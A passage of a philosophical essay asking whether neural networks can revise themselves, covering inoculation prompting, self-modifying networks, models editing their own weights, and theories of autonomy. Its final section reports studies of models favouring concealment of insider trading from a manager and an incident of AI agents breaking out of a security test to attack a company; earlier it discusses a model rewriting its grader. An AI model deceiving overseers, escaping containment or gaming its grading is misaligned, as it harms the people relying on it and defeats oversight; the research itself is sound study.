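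Dubiński and colleagues found that an instruction and its opposite can both trigger a trained behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the model its name using the answer format from those 90 examples, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this when the test omitted the instruction. When the test included it, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial when the test instead said "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a second training instruction, the behaviour returned only when the test used very similar wording.

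*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain which prompts bring back the unwanted behaviour. The prompts that do this most strongly produce activations similar to those from the original training instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the text alone. So the model's representations matter, but two instructions can have similar representations even when one forbids what the other requests.

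### Whether the network has a say

The update rule takes no account of where its data came from, as the river example suggested, but these experiments show that its effect on a trained network can depend on the source. Pythia learned more from a source with a good record, and the difference disappeared when the tags carried no information about reliability. Similarly, the walker would have changed her mind if her compass had turned out to be faulty. By Margolis and Laurence's undemanding standard, this kind of learning is at least partly rational, and it is certainly unlike acquiring a concept from a pill.

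Training produced this sensitivity, as a critic could point out, but that doesn't settle the matter, because people also learn which newspapers to trust from the newspapers' records. No one programmed Pythia to prefer the reliable tag. In the second stage, the preference didn't lower the training loss, because there were no questions to answer.

A stronger objection is that the network can't decline the change. In Pythia's first stage, the false definitions made its answers slightly worse than they would have been with no definitions, even though the same data showed that those definitions were false. Pythia learned to reproduce them as accurately as the true ones. A pupil made to copy out a false sentence a hundred times will also remember it, but she can still think it is false. Pythia did something like this only in part, by making less use of the false definitions.

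In these experiments, a network's representations affect how an update changes it, sometimes in a way that fits the evidence. But they don't determine whether the update happens, so the network doesn't meet the evaluation condition. A model might well criticise the insecure code if someone asked it to review the training examples, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include that step. For the model's criticism to stop an update, someone would have to run the model on the example first and use its answer to decide whether to train on it.

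## Networks that write their own updates

A network can't stop an update during ordinary fine-tuning, but engineers can have it do part of the training itself. Some networks compute changes to their own weights, others write their own training examples, and a preprint from November 2026 describes a language model that edits its weights with code. None of these systems controls all of its own training, and the parts that people still set differ between systems.

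### Learning while reading

In-context learning doesn't change the weights, but some researchers have argued that it implicitly performs gradient descent. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the model has to predict which number goes with 3. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer layer can find the answer by doing the arithmetic of a training step.

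In ordinary training, a network with one weight, starting at 0, would compute a gradient from both pairs. If the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient is −5. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step raises the weight to 1, so the network answers 3. The attention layer reaches the same answer without changing a weight. It multiplies the new input, 3, by the examples' inputs, 1 and 2, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies these by the examples' outputs, 2 and 4, which gives 6 and 24. These add up to 30, and multiplying by 0.1 (the learning rate divided by the number of pairs) gives 3. A second layer can do the same with the error that remains in each example. That brings the answer to 4.5, as a second training step would, which is closer to the correct answer of 6.

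The researchers then trained such simplified transformers on many small problems of this kind. The trained weights closely matched those they had worked out by hand, including a suitable learning rate. They called these transformers mesa-optimizers, meaning networks that have learned to run their own optimisation, but they expected this to explain only a limited part of what happens in real transformers.

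Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that the result carries over to language models. The simplified transformers were trained only on such problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution would need more than 99.99% of the numbers in some matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples at once gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMA's answers changed when the researchers shuffled the eight examples in its prompt.

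Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use, even for simple problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a faster method that also accounts for how quickly the gradient changes. In the example, the gradient changes by 2.5 for each unit of weight. Dividing 5 by 2.5 gives a step of 2, which reaches the right weight in one update.

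In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that a prompt has the same effect on part of a transformer as a certain change in its weights. Suppose attention passes on a 3 without the prompt and a 6 with it, and the next weight is 2. The result with the prompt is 12, which a weight of 4 would have produced without it. The model never computes this 4, and the equivalent weight would be different for a different final word. As the model reads, these imaginary changes form a sequence that can be written as gradient descent. But Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of additions can be written this way, so the form alone doesn't show that the model is learning anything.

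Comparisons of behaviour also suggest that fine-tuning and in-context learning are different processes. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models by both methods. While the models had only partly learned a language, both methods led them to favour similar strings of symbols, but the preferences diverged as the models improved. Fine-tuned models were also better at recognising new strings from the language they had learned. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, show that when a prompt contains a model's earlier attempts and their scores, attention can imitate the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

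A network that runs gradient descent inside itself is not necessarily closer to revising itself than one that doesn't. If it did only this, it would still settle on a river depth between the surveyor's record and the 0 from the blank form. A language model that reads a note explaining the 0 may well ignore the 0. If it does, that is evidence that in-context learning is a form of revision and not only gradient descent.

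When a model learns from its prompt, its weights and its procedure for learning stay as earlier training set them, and what it learns is lost when the text is removed. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tried to make this learning last by taking gradient steps on a document while the model was in use. Standard models predicted the document better, with a 5–20% lower loss, but they retrieved nothing from their updated weights on eight tests of memory and knowledge. An attempt to write facts into the weights this way stored the format of the facts and damaged the model's reasoning.

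### A matrix that changes itself

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that could change any of its own weights while running. It had special outputs for selecting a weight by its number, reading it and altering it. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, including Schmidhuber, built a version that changes many weights at once. A weight matrix is a table of weights, and theirs updates itself after every input by this equation:

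new W = W + σ(β) × (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

For each input, the matrix W produces an ordinary output, a key k, a query q and a number β. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The matrix currently returns v̄ for the key and v for the query. The function σ converts β to a number between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a learning rate. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table the same size as W.

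The key therefore determines which part of the matrix changes, the query determines the replacement values, and β determines how far the old values move toward them. Suppose the key selects almost only the first column of the matrix, the query selects almost only the second, and the learning rate is 0.5. If the first column contains a 2 where the second contains a 6, the 2 moves halfway to the 6 and becomes about 4.

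This update is a step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with φ(k) as the input, v as the target and σ(β) as the learning rate. A person supplied all three in the first section's example, but here the matrix produces them. Because the update can alter any part of the matrix, it also affects which keys, queries and learning rates the matrix will produce next.

Irie and colleagues tested whether such changes are useful. One network had to sort handwritten characters into five unfamiliar classes, receiving each correct label one step late. The images then suddenly switched to photographs. The network adapted and classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for a similar network in which the part that made the changes was fixed. On new levels of six video games, a self-modifying network averaged 20.0 points, while the same design without self-modification averaged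 15.3.

People still choose the equation, and gradient descent sets the starting weights, favouring those that lead to useful changes later. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) says these weights encode a "seed self-modification algorithm". In the games, the network also returned to its starting weights after each episode.

The system doesn't check its changes. The target v is whatever the matrix returns for the query, and the equation writes it in whether it is good or bad. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee the network will keep serving the objective it was trained for. So a network can have a great deal of control over its updates without evaluating them.

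### Writing one's own lessons

A language model can describe a change to itself in words. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in SEAL, a method with two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1890 and closed in 1950, the model might write that the bridge was in use for 60 years. A training program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage.

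The outer loop trains the model to write more useful lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists. The program tried each list on a separate copy of the model, then trained the model to make the list that tested best more likely. After two rounds, the researchers compared SEAL with other ways of learning from a passage. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the text.

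| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own list, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own list, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, while SEAL raised the score to 47.0%. That was only slightly better than the result with lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, though SEAL's lead was greater with 200 passages. The method can work without the model writing its own lessons, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a separate teacher model could write them.

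In a second experiment, a model learned to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to vary the examples and set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% after. The researchers had selected puzzles that could be solved with a good human-chosen configuration, which therefore scored 100%.

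"Self-Adapting Language Models" reports three limits. The model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Testing each list the model writes takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune a copy of the model on the list and then ask the copy questions. Each passage also has to come with questions and correct answers, so the method can't yet learn from ordinary text.

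The last limit also affects whether SEAL counts as self-revision. Dreyfus asked who supplies the reward, and in SEAL people still do, through the questions and answers. If a passage contained a mistake and the answers agreed with it, the outer loop would reward the model for learning the mistake effectively. The model decides how to study the passage, but the method includes no step in which it judges whether to believe it.

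### More choices for the model

In SEAL's main experiment, people wrote the instruction to list implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), Cheong, Cong and colleagues let the model write this instruction and choose the training settings, though the training method stayed the same.

In one version, the model could consult an archive of the best and worst instructions so far. At first it chose a learning rate so high that the fine-tuned copies answered only 4.4% of the test questions. Failed instructions from the same round went into the archive, and two rounds later the score was 45.1%. It then fell again. The best instruction written by people, which simply asked for several rewrites of the passage, had scored 50.3%. (These copies trained without the original passage, so the figures aren't comparable with SEAL's.)

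Without the archive, the model increasingly used metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, and its score stayed below 29%. In both versions, the instructions it wrote within a round soon became nearly identical. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the outer loop, which kept training the model on a few early successes until it stopped producing anything else. The model had more control than in SEAL, but selecting for successes narrowed how it used that control.

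*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), by Wang, Gupta and colleagues, addresses forgetting. A model reads a passage and chooses up to ten of its own layers, which a program then updates. The reward is higher if the updated model has learned the new passage and lower if it has forgotten earlier ones. Each update changes the model that chooses the next layers. The researchers report better learning and less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another. But they fix the strength of each update, and a separate model writes the training sentences.

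*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) uses a model's existing behaviour to limit how much training can change it. Before learning new data, the model generates some inputs and records its answers to them. During training, the program weakens any update that conflicts with those answers. This gives the network some resistance to change, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. However, the resistance depends on the model's earlier answers whether or not they were right, so it protects false beliefs as well as true ones.

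### Editing the weights directly

SEAL and its successors all rely on gradient descent to change the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked gradient descent and gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 tools for changing its own weights.

At the start of a session, the software gives the model a set of graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and reports how the model tends to fail, for example by repeating itself until it runs out of space. At each turn, the model writes a short rationale and takes one action. It can run code that reads or replaces weights, read the activations that a text produces, or compare its answers to practice problems with and without its edit. One of its tools weakens a matrix's output in a chosen direction. For example, if the matrix outputs (3, 4), halving the output in the direction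 of the first number changes it to (1.5, 4).

In eight sessions, the software also tested each finished edit on problems that the model could not otherwise access. The model then decided whether to submit the edit, and it withdrew in five of the sessions. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer of its answers ran out of space. The edited model also solved a problem on which the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times without reaching an answer.

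Access to its own weights is evidently of little use to a model that can't assess which changes would help. The 2-billion-parameter version of the model made no edits. The 4-billion version made edits that left it unable to solve anything, then withdrew them. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The researchers also gave the 27-billion-parameter model a damaged copy of itself, in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. They told it only that some values were corrupted. The model found the matrix and wrote new values. The copy then regained 83% of the original's accuracy on image tests, although the model had worked only with mathematics problems in text.

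This system is the closest in this section to the walker at the river, who ruled out one explanation by taking a bearing, because the model tested its edits and withdrew the bad ones. Those withdrawals are stronger evidence of self-revision than its best score, because they show that the outcome depended on the model's assessment.

People still chose the problems, the grading and the tools, and told the model to reduce its failures without lowering accuracy. Their software supplied the first diagnosis. The improvement also seems to be at least partly the loss of a bad habit, which is different from giving up a false belief. A person can revise a habit too, but the experiment doesn't show that the model could find a mistaken belief about the world in its weights and correct it.

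### Changing a successor

The model's own weights stay the same during these sessions. Its edits affect only the version it is testing, and each new session starts from the original weights. One could say that the model produced an improved successor but never changed itself.

AI systems already help build their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Researchers have also observed some models basing their actions on how training would change them.

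If a model designs the training of a new network that starts from random weights, it may be the author of the result, but it hasn't revised itself. The new network has no earlier mistakes to correct, and the designer's own mistakes remain uncorrected.

An edited copy is a harder case, because its weights match the original's except where the edit changed them. The copy repeats sentences less than the original did because the original judged that it should. The copy won't remember this, since the conversation in which the model tested its edits is not in its weights. But memory doesn't seem necessary for self-revision. Suppose a man chooses an operation that will cure his fear of flying and also erase his memory of the past week. He wakes up without the fear and doesn't know why, but he still chose to lose it.

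Once the man has lost his fear, nobody still has it, whereas the original model can keep running alongside the edited one and will still repeat sentences. Whether the model has revised itself therefore depends on what we count as the model. It hasn't if the model is a particular set of weights, but it has if the model is whatever the company currently runs under that name, much as an encyclopaedia revises an entry while old copies remain in libraries. The second definition is natural for practical purposes, but it makes self-revision depend partly on which file people decide to use.

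The training method of Wang and colleagues separates the two even more clearly. During training, a model goes through 50 passages and changes after each one. The researchers then use its record of good and bad choices to train the version it started from, rather than the changed model that made the choices. The next round begins with the newly trained version.

### The regress argument

The same objection can be raised against all of these systems. If a network decides how to change its weights, it must use some procedure to decide. If people gave it that procedure, the change is ultimately their doing. If the network chose the procedure, it used an earlier one to choose, and however far back this goes, the first procedure came from outside the network.

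Irie and colleagues faced an engineering version of this problem. In earlier designs, one network continually changed the weights of another, but the first network's own weights stayed fixed after training. Adding a third network to change those weights would leave the third network's weights fixed instead, and they observe that "such a hierarchy has no end". They combined all the levels in one matrix, so that the part that makes the changes can also change. This removes the need for a separate network with fixed weights, but the update equation stays fixed, like the rules that Turing called time-invariant, and gradient descent still chose the starting weights.

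The argument's premise is true of every system described here, but it doesn't follow that none of them could be the author of a change. To meet the argument's requirement, a learner would have to choose its first standard without relying on any standard. It could only do that arbitrarily, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to trust maps or its own eyes, and an arbitrary choice would give it no more authorship than a standard it had been given.

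The argument would also apply to the walker. She may once have had reasons for trusting compasses, but she can't have chosen her first way of judging evidence on the basis of evidence, because she would already have needed a way to judge it. If a fixed starting point rules out authorship, it does so for any learner that had a beginning. But if the walker can still be the author of her change of mind, a fixed starting point isn't enough to disqualify a network. The authorship condition requires only that a change happen because of the system's assessment, not that the system created its own ability to assess.

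A critic could complain more narrowly that the fixed rule matters because of how little it leaves the model to decide. Given the weights and the data, the rule in ordinary gradient descent completely determines the new weights. The instructions in the experiment by Fan and colleagues were also fixed, but they left the model to work out which weights to change, by how much, and whether to change any. The model's computations follow fixed rules too, but so do the walker's neurons. The complaint therefore counts against ordinary fine-tuning and against SEAL's acceptance of the passage, but much less against a model that can test an edit and withdraw it.

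The critic could also object that the model couldn't change its measure of success. It could reject an edit, but it couldn't reject correct answers in mathematics as the goal and have the grading changed. SEAL's model couldn't dispute the answers to its test questions either. The walker, however, could come to distrust her compass, or even her general habit of believing maps. This is a real difference between her and these systems, but it concerns what stays fixed, while the regress argument is about what was fixed first.

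Giving a model control of its own grading wouldn't by itself remove the difference. The model could get a perfect score by rewriting the grading program to accept every answer. To see that this was a mistake, it would need another standard, such as whether the answers were true, and it would have to keep that standard fixed while using it to judge the program. Similarly, the walker who doubts her compass needs something else, perhaps the position of the sun, to check it against.

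## Do humans choose their own revisions, and can instilled aims be one's own?

When the walker gave up her belief in the footbridge, connections in her brain changed in ways she didn't choose. Dreyfus had already described expert skill as a change in the brain that the expert doesn't direct. A defender of networks can argue that if a network doesn't revise itself because it doesn't choose how its weights change, then people don't revise themselves either, because they don't choose how their synapses change. Anyone who thinks the walker revised her belief therefore can't require a network to choose its weight changes before counting it as revising itself.

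A critic can answer that people raise their arms without choosing how their muscle fibres contract. In the same way, the walker may have decided that the bridge was gone without choosing how her synapses changed. This answer is reasonable if people can decide what to believe in roughly the way they decide to raise an arm, but many philosophers think they can't.

### Why nobody believes at will

Suppose a rich man offers the walker a thousand pounds to believe sincerely that the bridge is still there. She could raise her arm for the money, or say that she believed him, but she couldn't choose to believe it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1970 that this inability is more than a quirk of human psychology. *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief*, a 2002 article in *The Monist*, reports his remark that beliefs are things we "find we have". It also reports his contrast with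 blushing, which people can't do at will, though we can easily imagine people who could.

Williams argues from the premise that beliefs aim at truth. If the walker could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether it was true or not. Afterwards, if she knew how she had acquired it, she couldn't regard it as something she took to be true, so it wouldn't be a belief. She could therefore never recognise a success, and it is hard to see how she could know that she had the ability.

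The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary community, the Credamites, who occasionally will themselves to believe something and then forget doing so. They can do this only with beliefs for which they already have some evidence. Each of them knows that he sometimes does this, but he never knows this about any belief he currently holds. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, accepts that the example defeats Williams's argument as stated, but thinks Williams's conclusion is right for another reason.

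Suppose a woman will die unless she testifies convincingly that a butler is innocent. She thinks he is guilty, and she is a terrible liar, so she has an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent. If that reason convinces her, she ends up believing only that it would be good to think him innocent. To believe that he is innocent, she has to settle whether he did it, and her own safety has no bearing on that. According to Hieronymi, even a Credamite, an imagined person who can acquire a belief because it would be useful, doesn't believe at will. He gives himself the belief, as someone else might by taking a pill.

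Hieronymi distinguishes two ways in which people control their beliefs. In evaluative control, a person reassesses what is true. For example, a man who thinks the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes learns that he must leave in the rush hour, and reconsiders. Once he concludes that the drive will take longer, he already believes it and needs to do nothing more. In managerial control, a person acts to produce a belief, much as he might act to move a coffee cup. Someone who wants to believe that the lights in her office are on can do so by switching them on.

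On this account, the walker stopped believing in the bridge by settling the question of whether it was there, not by choosing to stop. The parity argument is therefore right that a network's lack of choice over its updates doesn't rule out self-revision. But the argument gives no reason to think that a network does revise itself, which would still require it to do something like settling a question.

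### What kind of control is a training step?

An ordinary gradient update resembles managerial control by someone else. Suppose a company trains a model to sound cheerful because customers like it. The company's reason concerns the habit's usefulness, and the update produces the habit without the model considering anything. The hypnotist controlled the walker's belief in much the same way.

The case is a little different when trainers correct "Sydney" to "Canberra", because their reason is relevant to which city is Australia's capital. But the trainers have answered the question themselves, and the update only makes the right answer more probable. A good teacher would give a pupil the evidence and let her work out the answer. The closest thing to reassessment within an update was that Pythia made less use of definitions from a source that had been wrong before.

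A model that writes its own training data exercises something more like managerial control over itself. People do this too when they choose what to study, but they usually keep a second chance to judge. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a woman can't sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home through a storm. Her wish to sleep gives her a reason to call them, but not a reason to believe they are safe. She judges that from what she hears on the phone. Similarly, a man who reads theology because he would like to be religious may find the books unconvincing. When a model writes itself a lesson and is then trained on it, ordinary fine-tuning gives it no chance to judge whether the lesson is convincing.

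The best example of something like evaluative control is a model that works through 17 × 23 and replaces 381 with 391. Its calculation bears on the question, and the correction consists only of answering that question differently. The answer changes while the weights stay the same, but people sometimes show a similar split. A woman who moves her cups to a different cupboard knows at once where they are, yet for a week she keeps reaching for the old one. Reconsidering a question can change a belief immediately, while a habit may change only with practice.

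### Dopamine and backpropagation

Habits depend partly on a brain signal that resembles one used in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. These neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the light and responded little to the juice. If the light came on but no juice followed, the neurons fired less when the juice was due.

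Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that this pattern matches a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If the juice is worth 1, unexpected juice gives an error of 1 − 0 = 1, fully expected juice gives 1 − 1 = 0, and expected juice that never arrives gives 0 − 1 = −1. The Q-learning system that learned to pick up a key used this kind of error. Researchers later stimulated dopamine neurons directly and showed that the signal can cause learning. Some neuroscientists still dispute the interpretation. In 2022, one group proposed that dopamine helps animals work backwards from a reward to whatever caused it.

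It is more doubtful whether brains use anything like backpropagation. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that the method was biologically unrealistic. One difficulty is that backpropagation sends the error back through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forward. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so a brain would need a separate return path with matching strengths.

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the match needn't be exact. They gave artificial networks return paths with fixed random strengths, and the networks still learned, because their forward connections gradually came to fit the return paths. In the first section's chain of two weights, a return strength of 0.5 instead of 1 would give the first weight a signal of −2 instead of −4, which is too small but has the right sign. Some researchers now think that the cortex approximates backpropagation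 by comparing patterns of activity. Others propose that the brain first settles into the activity it should have produced, then adjusts its synapses to make that activity more likely. Experiments haven't shown which view is right.

If brains learn from error signals under fixed rules, and people revise their beliefs, then learning this way doesn't prevent a creature from revising its beliefs. This answers a critic who dismisses training as mere error correction. But it doesn't show that networks revise anything, because the same mechanism could retrain the woman's hand without her reconsidering where the cups are. Even if brains used nothing like backpropagation, that wouldn't show that networks can't revise themselves, because a trained network might still weigh evidence, just as an abacus and a pocket calculator can both add.

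The dopamine signal is also produced inside the animal, whereas a separate program computes a network's loss. This difference matters if an internal signal makes the standard of success the animal's own. But the monkey didn't choose to like juice, and people don't choose what their brains first treat as rewarding either.

### Aims that someone else put there

Philosophers of free will have long asked when outside influence stops a person's aims from being her own, mostly to determine whether she is morally responsible for what she does. Self-revision need not involve blame, since a person can correct a mistaken belief that was nobody's fault, but it raises a similar problem. If someone else gave her the values she uses to assess herself, her assessment may not be entirely her own.

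Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth is a good test of whether instilled aims can be one's own. As Hakli and Mäkelä quote it in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now loves her long days and, on reflection, approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in the relevant respects, the difference in autonomy must come from their histories.

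Harry Frankfurt disagreed, because he thought only the present structure of a person's will mattered. On his view, if Beth really endorses her new desires, how she came to have them is irrelevant.

De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), distinguish cases like Beth's from those in which someone designs a person from the start. In another of Mele's stories, a goddess who can predict everything in a deterministic universe creates an embryo so that the man it grows into, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. One explanation of what went wrong in Beth's case is that the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess her own values. This can't explain what is wrong in Ernie's case, because he had no such ability to bypass when the goddess created him.

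A network's initial training is more like Ernie's creation, because a network with random weights has no values to override. Fine-tuning a finished model is more like what happened to Beth, but only if the model could assess its own habits before the company changed them.

Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue that responsibility is incompatible with determinism. In his example, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Pereboom varies the cause of Plum's selfishness: neuroscientists steer his reasoning directly, they program him in advance, a selfish society brings him up, or he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between each version and the next, so he concludes that if Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists steer him, the ordinary man isn't responsible either. Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction that an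 open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible, and so shouldn't be certain that the manipulated one isn't.

The parity argument can be reversed in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that since nobody fully controls how she gets her values, Beth might be as responsible as everyone else, or everyone else might be as unfree as Beth. A defender of networks who relies on parity alone could end up showing that people don't revise themselves.

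For beliefs, at least, I see no need to accept that conclusion.

Suppose Beth finds a bad inference in one of her new papers and rewrites the page. The dean is the reason she was working, but she noticed the mistake and judged that it needed correcting. An instilled aim can lead someone to work while the corrections she makes are still her own. This is harder to say when she reconsiders whether to work so much, because the brainwashers chose the values she now uses to decide.

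### Engineered robots and brought-up children

In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza gave an account of how a person's way of choosing can become her own through its history. They held that someone is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism, such as her ordinary practical reasoning, that is her own and responds to reasons well enough. The mechanism becomes her own through a process of taking responsibility, which includes coming to see herself, on good evidence, as someone others can fairly praise and blame. Children usually learn to see themselves this way from how people respond to what they do.

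This kind of history doesn't obviously exclude designed systems. Fischer and Ravizza allowed that a person could be responsible even if others had engineered her character, provided they had done so thoroughly enough. But a model wouldn't meet their standard just by producing a sentence that accepts responsibility, since a company could train it to produce that sentence without giving it any evidence.

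Hakli and Mäkelä are stricter about robots. They argue that even if engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values, those robots would lack autonomy, because programming a character is more like brainwashing than like growing up. They reached the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument relies on Mele's idea of a compelled value, which a person can't shed, can't put herself in a position to shed, and didn't arrange to be bound by. They point out that even a robot that learns needs an initial objective, such as a reward function, or it would have no motivation to learn. Engineers supply this objective, and the robot can't get rid of it. They contrast the robot with a mercenary, the son of a tyrannical soldier, who grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly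 all his values and becomes a peace activist.

One objection is that genes and upbringing give people their characters too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, and that outside causes don't undermine autonomy merely by determining what someone is like. But they also agree with Mele that compulsion doesn't require an agent behind it, so evolution can compel as well as engineers can. A baby feels hunger and dislikes pain before she can assess anything, and she will never be able to get rid of either. If this makes what she later does from hunger or pain less than her own, very little human behaviour is fully anyone's own. If it doesn't, a robot's starting objective shouldn't by itself rule out the robot's autonomy. Even the soldier's son must have kept something, perhaps a dislike of suffering, and judged the rest by it.

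Hakli and Mäkelä's argument also fits a robot still learning from rewards better than it fits a network whose training has ended. The finished network has only the dispositions that training gave it, and whether it could get rid of one depends on the system. For instance, the model that Fan and colleagues equipped with editing tools could weaken the habit of repetition in a copy of itself.

### The power to resist, question and leave

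The comparison with upbringing shows that an instilled value can become a person's own, but not that every instilled value does. Suppose parents teach their daughter that lying is always wrong. At four she mostly accepts this, but she also asks why, sulks and lies about eating biscuits, so her parents have to explain their reasons. At fourteen she hears her father falsely praise her grandmother's cooking and asks whether that was wrong. At twenty she can move out, and her parents can no longer control what she hears. If she still thinks lying is wrong at thirty, after many chances to change her mind, it is more plausible that the value is her own.

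Aristotle suggested that a careless man can be responsible for his carelessness if it came from his earlier choices. Some later philosophers similarly hold that people can be responsible for their character if they are able to change it, even though they didn't create themselves from nothing.

If her parents had instead taught her that doubt was a sin and kept her away from strangers, then at thirty she might hold the same view of lying without having had those chances, even though no neuroscientist had touched her brain. Garnett (2015) argues in *Freedom and Indoctrination* that ordinary indoctrination violates a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy, and that this also helps explain the more fanciful manipulation cases. Since parents can leave a child more or less room to question them, whether a value is one's own is probably a matter of degree.

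By this measure, a network in ordinary training has less independence than the girl had at four. It can't refuse an update or make the trainers explain it. It also can't leave, since the company can retrain it whenever it likes. An indoctrinated child learns too, but she has no means to do anything about what she has learned, which counts against Räz's view that learning gives a system control.

Engineers could give a model some of this independence by letting it veto training examples. But a model could use the veto to protect its mistakes from correction, as people often do when they refuse to listen to criticism.

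### Finding out whose objective it is

Even if a model can have aims of its own, it is hard to tell from its behaviour which ones they are. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it prints that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it prints that it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, the output looks like a plan to cheat and hide it, although nothing in the program favours deceiving anyone. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive her listeners using a strategy that somebody else supplied. A language model can get such a script from its prompt or its training data.

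Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, on a story about a trading program called Alpha, which has used an illegal tip and must report to its manager, Amy. To exclude the effect of random sampling, Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before a token was chosen. When Amy didn't already know about the tip, this preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did. This suggests the chance of misleading her affected the models' preferences, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question.

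That still doesn't show whose aim the concealment served. In another test, Shkolnikov compared two prompts. Both gave the models an objective and circumstances that made concealment useful, but only one also spelled out the tactic. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the objective alone had not led the models to the same strategy. In a separate comparison, telling Alpha to maximise returns made both models favour concealment more, even when concealment would lose money. A model that was really pursuing returns should have favoured it less. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks on how the models represented the payoffs fell short.

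Shkolnikov asks for causal evidence that an objective organises a system's behaviour. This draws on Donald Davidson's point that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. Researchers can look for such evidence by changing the prompt, the assigned role and the software around the model. If the apparent aim disappears when they remove the software, it came from outside the model. Shkolnikov applies this to the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The prompt had set their task, and software kept calling the models until it met a stopping condition. Shkolnikov takes the attack as strong evidence of the models' capabilities, but not of malicious aims of their own. Even if a model persisted without the software, that wouldn't prove much, since a language model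 keeps producing text until it produces a token that marks the end.

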